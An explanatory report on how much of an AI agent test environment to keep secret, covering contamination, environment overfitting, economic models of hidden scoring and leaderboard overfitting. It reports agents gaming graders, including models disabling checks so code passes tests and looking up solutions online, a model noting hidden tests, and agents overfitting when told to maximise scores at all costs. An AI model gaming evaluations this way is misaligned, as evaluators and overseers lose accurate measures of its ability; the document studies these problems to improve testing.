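# Secret and Published Test Environments for AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

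## What a test environment contains and which parts can be kept secret

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. A program that opens files, runs commands and edits code until it has fixed a bug is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a single question is not. Government institutes, independent evaluators and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test agents by placing them in an environment, such as a game, a simulated office or a code repository, and scoring what they do there. The environment is everything the agent encounters in the test: the world or software it acts in, the task, any other agents, and the grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the agent's actions.

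The builders of a test environment must decide how much of it to publish. Developers can tune their agents to a published environment, deliberately or by accident, while outsiders cannot inspect a secret one. How serious each problem is depends on which parts are kept secret and from whom.

Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold (also called a "harness"), the code around the model that gives it prompts, memory and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures "the harness and the model working together". The scaffold can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the 300 coding problems in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

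The transcript is the full record of the agent's observations, actions and reasoning in one run. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, and it can differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservations database contains a booking.

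### A bug repair, taken apart

One example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a software repair test built from 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and the fixes that the projects' own programmers wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one of these problems, a complaint that the login code in Django, a framework for building websites, queries the database even when it has received no username.

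The agent gets this complaint and a complete copy of the code from before the fix. The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The agent has to find the right place to change and produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The programmers' own patch added two lines, which make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing. The evaluator applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The second group passed before and should still pass, which shows that the repair has broken nothing else. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

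A written exam has questions, an answer key and a rule for adding up marks. The bug repair task has these and several other parts, and an evaluator can publish or withhold each one separately.

| Part of the environment | In the bug repair | What advance knowledge of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The user's complaint | Training on this problem or on close imitations |
| World state | The old code, and whatever else is on the machine | Knowing where the fault lies, or where traces of the fix remain |
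| Tools | A file editor, a command line, perhaps the internet | Tuning the scaffold to exactly these tools |
| Other agents | None here; a simulated customer in a customer-service test | Learning a strategy that works only on these partners |
| Grader code | The two groups of tests | Passing the checks without doing the work |
| Answer key | The programmers' own patch | Copying it |
| Scoring rule | All tests must pass; the score is the share of problems solved | Putting effort where the points are |

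The world state is the part evaluators most easily overlook. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, warns that a coding environment can contain the task's solution, in the code's version history or in files left over from building the task. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, agents found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file.

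Keeping the answer key secret does not protect the grader, because an agent can cheat it without seeing a correct answer. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the same centre in 2025, distinguish two kinds of cheating that they found in its transcripts. In solution contamination, the model gets information that gives the solution away; some models looked up newer versions of the code on the internet. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring; some models made code pass its tests by disabling the checks inside the code.

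The grader code can also contain information that is missing from the task text. In another SWE-bench problem, a user of the scikit-learn library complains that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the problem nearly impossible to solve as given, but it would be easy for an agent that had already seen the test.

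The same runs can yield very different scores under different scoring rules. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will pass about 98% of the time under a rule that requires at least one success in three attempts (1 − 0.25³), but about 42% of the time under a rule that requires all three to succeed (0.75³).

Transcripts are the best evidence of what an agent did, but they also record what it saw, so an evaluator who publishes them publishes much of the environment too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives non-public tests as one reason evaluators may be unable to share transcripts.

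### When other agents are part of the environment

In a multi-agent test, several agents act in the same world and affect one another's results. As Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) write in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, "one agent's behavior constitutes (part of) another agent's environment." Suppose a game has eight seats and the evaluator fills five of them with agents whose strategies no longer change. For the three agents under test, the responses of those five are part of the environment, just like the walls and the physics. The eight-player game is then mathematically a three-player game with more complicated rules.

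Leibo and colleagues name the parts of a multi-agent test. The substrate is the world and its rules, without the other players. The focal population is the agents under evaluation, and the background population is the other agents, supplied by the evaluator, that the focal agents must deal with. An evaluator can therefore publish the substrate and keep the background population secret. Melting Pot does roughly this by letting developers train in the substrate but not with the background population.

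A familiar environment can be hard for an agent when its co-players are unfamiliar, because a strategy that works with one set of co-players may be useless with another. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that does not know in advance whether its cars will be the most common on the road or a small minority among human drivers and rival makes.

Some tests that appear to involve a single agent also have co-players. For example, tests of customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer. The evaluator can reveal or conceal the customer's character, the customer's instructions, and which model plays the part.

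### Public, semi-private and private sets

Evaluators usually divide their environments into groups with different access rules. Anyone may inspect and practise on the public set, while the evaluator withholds the private set from developers and the public and controls every run on it.

Semi-private test sets exist because companies offer many of the strongest models only through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. The models run on the companies' own computers, so an evaluator must send them the test material. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with a school exam. A student remembers little of the exam and is unlikely to spread it widely, whereas a company can log every item in full, and the log may end up in later training data. A semi-private set is therefore unpublished,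 but the companies whose models have taken the test could have seen it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, uses all three kinds. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of wordless puzzle games with 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games and reserves the fully private ones for a prize competition and a very small number of partners. Under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, every company must agree to retain no data from the test, but the foundation acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time, which is why it calls the games used for commercial models semi-private.

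A law or a contract can decide the matter as well. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built a harder set of software problems in three parts:

- 731 public problems, from 11 open-source projects;
- 276 problems from 18 code collections that they bought from start-up companies, where they publish the results but cannot legally release the code;
- 858 problems from 12 further open-source projects, which they keep back so that they can later check whether developers have fitted their agents to the public problems.

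They ran the start-ups' problems on commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so that group is in effect semi-private, although they do not use the word. They call the 858 problems "held-out", which is generally a looser term than "private". Developers keep a held-out environment out of development and use it only for scoring, but it may be available for anybody to download.

### Hidden from whom

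"Secret" can mean hidden from the developer, from the model or from the public, and material hidden from one may be visible to another. The SWE-bench tests are hidden from the model while it works, but anyone else, including its developer, can read them because the projects they come from publish their code, fixes and tests on the internet. A company that trains on public code may therefore train its model on the answers months before the test begins. Contamination occurs when test material, or solutions to it, reach a model through its training data or during the test itself.

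Hiding information from the model alone can serve a different purpose, which is to make discovering that information part of the task. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. The designers also withhold the games' informal names, because a name might hint at what to do. Even if a developer knew a game thoroughly, the model would still start it uninformed, as long as nothing about the game had entered its training or scaffold.

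An evaluator may also want to conceal that a test is taking place, but often cannot. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked on a different Django problem, it could not see the contents of the hidden tests, but its written reasoning included the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

The public has the least access to test environments. A company that has run its model on a semi-private set has had the chance to see tasks that outside researchers have not. A laboratory that writes and runs a test for its own use may have full access to it while everyone else has none.

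### Content and design

Truong and colleagues also distinguish a test's content from its design. The content includes the tasks or prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, the thresholds, and the method of combining single results into one score. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. In the bug repair example, the Django complaint, the old code and the tests are content. The design includes the claim that such repairs measure skill in software engineering, and would include a study comparing agents' scores with their usefulness to working programmers.

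Evaluators have established terms for describing a test's design. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "measurement construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that ability. The guide also asks evaluators to write down a protocol, the full set of procedures for choosing items, prompting the model and scoring its output. A general description of the protocol explains the test's design, while the exact prompts and thresholds are part of its content.

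Scoring is the hardest part to classify as content or design. Truong and colleagues count the method of combining results as content, but elsewhere in the same paper they list scoring criteria among the things that a transparent design discloses. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its scoring formula and keeps the games secret. For each level that an agent completes, the formula divides the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the agent took and squares the result, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1%. Developers therefore know that wasted moves lower the score, but not which moves will be wasted. Truong and colleagues favour private content with public design, but a test can keep either, both or neither secret.

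These choices involve two conflicting goals. One is a score that reflects general ability, meaning how well the agent would do across the whole range of environments the test represents, including ones nobody has prepared it for. Environment overfitting (tuning an agent to the test's own environments at the expense of that wider range) and contamination both prevent the score from reflecting general ability. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a fragment of the Django login complaint and asked what it remembered, the model wrote out the two-line fix, so its success on that problem would reveal little about its skill at repairing code.

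It is also valuable for outsiders to be able to check a result by running the test again, looking for faults in the tasks and finding out who had access to them. For example, the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 report of April 2026 describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but its testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private set. The foundation may have revised its view after more testing. Outsiders cannot check which set is harder, because they would need to play the 55 semi-private games.

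## Why hiding the environment protects the score

One reason to keep a test environment secret is to prevent environment overfitting. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) analysed this problem for agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The paper predates agents built on language models, but its argument also applies to them because it assumes only a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who runs the agent through a series of independent trials and reports a score.

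The argument for hiding the environment assumes a self-interested designer who will submit whichever agent scores best, even one that would do badly everywhere else. Most researchers probably don't cheat, and their bias is typically unintentional. But if a test holds up against a designer who cares only about the score, other designers no longer have to watch for their own biases.

A score on a research test usually matters only as evidence of how a learning method would do on a wider range of problems, which Whiteson and colleagues call the target distribution. Mountain Car, for example, is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and nobody needs a solution to it for its own sake. An agent overfits the evaluation when it does well on the test but not on the target distribution.

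### Data overfitting and environment overfitting

The best-known form of overfitting is data overfitting. A program that learns to recognise cats from 1,000 photographs may pick up peculiarities of those photographs and fail on new ones, so researchers test it on photographs they kept out of training. Reinforcement learning rarely has this problem, because a simulator produces fresh data in every run.

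Environment overfitting happens when the designer customises the learning method itself to one environment. A simulator makes this worse because the designer can keep trying different learning rates, starting values and ways of describing the situation to the agent until almost nothing about the coming test is uncertain. In the extreme case, the designer submits a Mountain Car agent that already contains the best driving strategy, so it beats every agent that has to learn one, even though it learns nothing itself.

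Suppose a test is meant to represent ten equally important environments, and the evaluator has published one of them. Agent A's designer has tuned it to the published environment, so it scores 1.0 there and 0.2 on each of the other nine. Agent B scores 0.7 on each of the ten. A ranks first on the published environment, but its average over all ten is (1.0 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.28, while B's is 0.70.

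Specialisation is not always a fault. Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting, as opposed to overfitting, when the designer tailors an agent to the target distribution at the expense of its performance in other environments. A coding agent that can repair only Python programs fits a test of Python repair, but may be overfitted to a test that contains only Python and is meant to measure software engineering in general. The evaluator must therefore say what the test represents before anyone can tell whether the agent is overfitted.

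### Drawing the test environments at random

The paper's remedy is to test each agent on several environments drawn at random. A generalized environment G = (Θ, μ) consists of a set of environments Θ and a probability distribution μ, which gives the chance of drawing each one. The evaluator draws a new environment for every trial. In one competition task, for example, an agent had to keep a helicopter hovering in wind that was unknown and different in each trial, so the agent had to adapt during the flight.

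In the ten-environment example, A would still rank first one time in ten if the test used a single environment drawn at random. With two different environments, A would never rank first, because its average would be at most (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

Whiteson and colleagues describe three ways of using G. In the open methodology, the designer knows G and can draw as many practice environments from it as they want. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. Tuning an agent to a particular environment helps little because that environment will probably not come up. An agent that does well across G is doing what the evaluator asked for. This method requires no secrecy, but Θ must be very large. If it contained only ten environments, all public, the designer could write a separate strategy for each.

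The open methodology also relies on G being the right distribution. An evaluator who wants helicopters to hover in real weather may have only limited wind data, and a designer who knows the evaluator's wind model can build an agent that handles the winds in that model but fails in others. The paper calls it uncertainty overfitting when an agent does well in G but poorly in the true target distribution, which G only approximates.

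The secret methodology protects the score by hiding G from the designer. The designer gets a small, fixed set of tuning environments, and the evaluator tests the agent on others from the same source. Since many different distributions could have produced the tuning environments, the designer does best to build an agent that can handle any of them. The evaluator doesn't have to write down Θ and μ, as long as they can sample environments. This is useful when nobody understands the target well enough to define it, as is arguably normal for tests of office work or software engineering.

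The drawback is that designers can no longer run the test themselves, so a neutral third party whom everyone trusts has to run it. Whiteson and colleagues consider this feasible for one-shot events such as competitions, where all agents take the test at about the same time, and several later contests worked this way. They think it is probably infeasible for comparing agents over the years, because the environments would have to stay hidden throughout, and even the scores can reveal them, as the next section explains.

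In principle, a third method avoids the choice between the two. In the meta-generalized methodology, an evaluator draws a distribution G at random from a published collection, runs the agent on a series of environments from G, then repeats with another G. During each series, the agent can learn what kind of world it is in. An evaluator who is unsure about real winds could publish many wind models, and an agent would have to do well on whichever one was drawn. This protects against uncertainty overfitting without secrecy, but it may take too many trials to be practical.

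An experiment in the same paper shows how the choice of evaluation method can change which ideas look good. Tile coding divides the range of each sensor reading into cells and learns a value for each cell. In its simple form, it must be given the range in advance. The researchers built a version that adjusts the range as it runs. This ability is worthless on a single published environment, because the designer can measure the range beforehand. So they made randomised variants of Mountain Car and two other standard exercises, tried 3,024 settings of each type of agent on 25 tuning environments, and ran the best of each type on 100 new ones. The adaptive agent clearly beat an agent with one fixed range for all environments, and roughly matched a "cheater" that received the correct range every time. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour the adaptive agent, so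 the result shows that such a test can detect adaptability but gives little evidence of how much adaptability matters in practice.

Testers who use many environments must also decide how to combine the scores. Reward scales are often arbitrary. A Mountain Car agent loses 1 point per step, but the designers could just as well have chosen 1,000. If the published environment in the example above used a scale 20 times as large, A would average 2.18 and B 2.03, which would put A back in first place although neither agent had changed. One alternative to averaging is to count how often one agent outscores the other in the same environment, which B does nine times out of ten.

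### What to hold out depends on the claim

According to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tests of language-model agents typically consist of a few hundred fixed tasks, so an agent could in principle get a perfect score on many of these tests by looking up stored answers. They consider this a much more serious problem than contaminated training data, because a developer can write knowledge of the test tasks directly into the agent's code. Publishing the distribution for such a test means publishing the test itself, so the open methodology can't be used.

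Holding back some tasks helps only if they differ from the public ones in the right way. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the ability a test claims to measure, the more the held-out environments should differ from those available for development. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks (standardised tests) into four levels of generality and checked whether each held out the kind of material its level called for.

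| What the test claims to measure | What the evaluator should hold out | Benchmarks that do |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a website that may get a new layout | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
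| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks passed, even though the researchers also counted those whose designers had only announced a suitable held-out set. Another 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. By the same standard, the 858 held-out problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from projects absent from its public set, can support a claim about repairing unfamiliar code but not about other kinds of computer work.

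One of the 33 is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. When Kapoor and colleagues examined it, an agent called STeP led the ranking with 35.8%, over 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for specific tasks in the benchmark. Several tasks involve opening a Reddit user's profile, which STeP does by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This procedure stops working if the site changes its address format. An agent may need dozens of such steps in one task, and if each of 24 steps had a 1% chance of failing, about 21% of tasks would fail.

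STeP's developers set out to write reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, and the design suits that purpose. But STeP's score is a misleading measure of how well agents handle the web. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on websites it was not built for. They hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, since building a test without them is much easier than inspecting every agent. They also advise keeping held-out environments secret.

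### Economic models of unpredictable tests

Economists had studied the same problem in people long before. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test.

In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and only the employee knows which is easier for them. The employer wants both done. Suppose each unit of the harder task takes 1.5 times as much effort, so that the same total effort produces either 12.5 units of the easier task or 5 units of each. Suppose also that the employer values the task that gets less work three times as highly as the other, so that the work is worth (3 × the smaller amount + the larger amount)/4. Balanced work is then worth 5, and work on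 the easier task alone about 3.1. If the employer pays the same for every unit, the employee does only the easier task. Paying more for the harder task does not solve the problem, because the employer does not know which task is harder, and an employee who finds the better-paid task easier will do only that one.

The employer can do better by announcing two pay formulas, one that mainly rewards the first task and one that mainly rewards the second, and choosing between them at random. An employee who dislikes risk will work on both tasks to be safe under either formula, but the employer has to pay more to compensate for the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better if the employer knows the employee's preferences, if the employee dislikes risk too little to work on both tasks, or if the employer has too little need for balanced work. Their result also depends on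 using simple formulas, in which pay rises in proportion to measured performance. If the employer could use any formula, however complex, a published one could do as well for less money.

Truong and colleagues apply this model to AI tests, with the evaluator as the employer and the AI developer as the employee. Two of the assumptions fit well enough, since developers know better than evaluators which tasks are easy for their models, and evaluators usually want broad ability. The assumption about risk is more doubtful, because a developer who can enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result benefits from an unpredictable score.

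Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people are averse to risk. In their model, people can raise their scores at a cost, but doing so never makes them more qualified. Suppose half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Being accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the evaluator accepts everyone who scores 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores, and the evaluator is right about only half of the applicants. If the evaluator also accepts a random half of those who score 1, a higher score improves an applicant's chances by only 0.5. That equals the cost, so nobody has a reason to raise their score. The evaluator then judges all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones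 correctly, so accuracy rises to 75%.

This works only if the evaluator keeps their word. Once applicants have chosen not to cheat, the evaluator could get every decision right by accepting only the 2s. Applicants who expect the evaluator to do that will cheat.

Truong and colleagues cite both models in support of private test content, but in both, the possible rules and their probabilities are public and only the result of the draw is unknown. Braverman and Garg call secrecy impractical because some information is bound to leak. The models therefore support the open methodology, which draws fresh environments from a known distribution, better than they support one fixed set that the evaluator keeps hidden for years.

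### When it is better to publish the criteria

People who try to raise a score sometimes improve at what it measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a published rule will lead people to improve. One of their examples is a student who can study, cheat in the exam or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to both the exam and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 4 points to the exam only and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework only. If only the exam counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the exam and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 6 points and an hour of either shortcut adds 4, so a student who knows the grading rule will study. But if each shortcut added 10 points an hour, the student could match an hour of study with 18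 minutes of cheating and 18 minutes of copying, so no choice of weights would make studying the best option.

In general, an evaluator can find a rule that rewards the desired effort if and only if people cannot gain by switching that effort to something else. For AI agents, this means publishing an environment does little harm when the easiest way to raise the score is to make the agent more capable. That is plausible for a large, varied test set whose grader is hard to fool, but it was not true of WebArena, where hand-written procedures were enough to take first place.

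Making a test stricter does not remove the incentive to game it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, and real improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. In this model, moving the pass mark changes who chooses each option, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort each option takes and how well it works. People just short of the mark always choose manipulation. Secrecy can help because it makes manipulation less likely to work.

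Secrecy can also discourage people from preparing at all. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to speed checks. In its example, one police officer covers ten roads and the fine for speeding is 100. If the officer's location is secret, the expected fine on each road is 10. This deters drivers who value speeding at 5, but those who value it at 20 will speed on every road. With such drivers, the police would do better to announce the officer's location and keep at least that road safe. Lazear likewise concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning hard.

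Secrecy can even make the evaluator's own judgements worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. Another of Braverman and Garg's examples can illustrate this. One hundred people have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. An evaluator who expects some cheating announces a pass mark of 52. The people at 50 and 51 raise their scores to 52, those below 50 don't find it worthwhile, and every decision is correct. If the evaluator hides the mark and everyone guesses 51, the qualified people at 50 and 51 both end up with 51 and fail, so the price of opacity is 2 percentage points. The guessed rule differs from the real one only for a score of 51, but it leads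 to two wrong decisions because people who raise their scores stop at the mark they expect.

Hiding a scoring rule can also make the evaluator more accurate, when wrong guesses about the rule happen to cancel the evaluator's own mistakes. Any loss of accuracy from hiding the rule matters less for a test whose creator has not adjusted the scoring to allow for gaming. In experiments with data on loan applications, Ghalme and colleagues found that a hidden rule can disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who have fewer other people's results to learn from.

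## How repeated scoring reveals a secret environment

Each score that a hidden test environment returns reveals a little about it. Developers who can submit repeatedly may use the scores to fit their agents to the hidden tasks without seeing them. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, because each submission depends on the results of earlier ones. They developed most of the theory for machine learning contests, where competitors usually submit a list of answers instead of an agent.

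### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at the task. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a leaderboard shows how many answers are right.

1. A competitor fills in 100 answer sheets at random and submits them all. Most score within 5 or so of 50.
2. The competitor keeps the sheets that scored above 50, of which there are about 46. They average about 54, so each agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance.
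3. For each question, the competitor takes the majority answer among these sheets. Many small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 72.

With 1,000 random sheets, the combined sheet would score about 97. The competitor would have nearly all the answers without knowing the subject, and would still score about 50 on new questions.

With k submissions and n hidden questions, the attack inflates the score in proportion to √(k/n) until the score nears its maximum. A hundred times as many submissions therefore produce ten times as much inflation. If the competitor had to fix all k submissions before seeing any scores, the largest error would be proportional to √((log k)/n), which barely changes as k rises.

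Rounding the scores helps only if the steps are larger than about 1/√n for n questions, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, rounded to 0.001 points. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a Kaggle-style leaderboard that scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 random answers. The leaderboard showed a large improvement, but the final submission was right on only about half of the other 8,000.

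Real evaluators do reuse small hidden sets this heavily. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Competitors can keep whichever changes to their programs raise the score, although random guessing does not work on ARC's puzzles, which are not yes-or-no questions.

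### Leaderboards that release less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if the score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Most random answer sheets would reveal nothing new, and each improvement would make the next less likely.

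The proof counts the possible histories of a contest. A competitor's next submission can depend only on what the leaderboard has shown so far, and a leaderboard that rarely changes has relatively few possible histories. This limits how many different submissions the competitor could end up making, and so the chance that one of them fits the hidden questions by luck. With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this bound by about 11%, while √(k/n) grows tenfold. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n).

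Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with M accounts, keeping the error below ε takes roughly M/ε³ hidden examples, so ten accounts require a test set ten times as large as one account does. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the exact best scores the Ladder releases, and proposes releasing estimates from random resamples of the hidden data instead.

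*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a "reusable holdout" for developers who also have a training set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the developer's result on the training set with the result on the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the developer learns only that the hidden result is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

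To keep m answers within τ of the truth, with a probability of failure of at most β, the number of hidden examples must be of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

Since m appears only inside logarithms, the number of answers can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as B grows more slowly than the square of that size. So a developer can check almost any number of ideas that hold up, but only a limited number that turn out overfitted.

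Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data. They gave each of 20,000 examples a random yes-or-no label and 10,000 random features, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the examples for training and half as the hidden set, chose features that seemed to predict the label in both halves, and built a classifier from 500 of them. With an ordinary hidden set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, even with a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

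### Picking the best of several results

A developer can also benefit from repeated scoring by reporting only the highest score, even without learning anything from the scores. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 hidden tasks. Its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5/100)). If the developer submits ten equally good variants and their scores are independent, the highest score will average about 57.7%, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With 1,000 tasks, it would average about 52.4%.

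The gain is smaller if the variants tend to pass and fail the same tasks, since their scores then rise and fall together. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the gain, because its expected score is still 50%.

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, became the centre of a dispute about this practice. It tests chatbots rather than agents. Users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had tested 10. Developers could choose which variant to release, and the other variants' scores stayed private.

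In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers disclose in the paper that several of them worked for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

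Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread in the variants' scores. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not distinguish choosing a lucky variant from choosing a better one, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

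Arena is probably right that luck alone has a small effect. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within their margins of error, which are about 20 points each. But the "better" variant may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters, and new votes from the same kind of voters would not correct for that. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison objected that companies can keep their other scores private, which rewards gaming and hides how well they are doing at building useful models.

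### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Contests have shown much less adaptive overfitting than the theory allows. Kaggle divides each hidden test set into a part that supplies the scores during the contest and a part that decides the final ranking. It calls these parts "public" and "private", but withholds the answers to both. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even in a contest with over 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, any effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

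Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided the data randomly. One used 400 examples for the running scores and 100 for the final ranking, and another used 209 for each. Small sets also produce larger differences by chance, so these gaps do not prove that competitors overfitted. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which reviews 15 years of contests, likewise finds that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

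In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new versions of two image recognition tests that researchers had reused for almost ten years, repeating the original procedures for collecting and labelling images. Accuracy on the new versions was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, which at first looks like overfitting.

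Recht and colleagues split the drop into three possible parts: adaptation to the old test images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. The new sets were too large for chance to explain the drop. If adaptation had caused it, newer models should have lost more than older ones, since their designers had more time to tune them to the old images. But the ranking stayed almost the same, and newer models lost less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. A lower score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the evaluator knows the two tests are equally difficult.

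Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason reuse may do so little harm is that developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder voluntarily. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation by having AI agents act as developers and train models on eight datasets. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents shown full scores. A new agent could also usually reproduce a successful strategy from a summary of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too short to hold much detail about the hidden examples.

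The result changed when the researchers gave the agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the agents scored more than 10% better on the test data than on data they had not seen. The reassuring results therefore depend partly on developers not trying to exploit the test.

### Why agent tests may be more vulnerable

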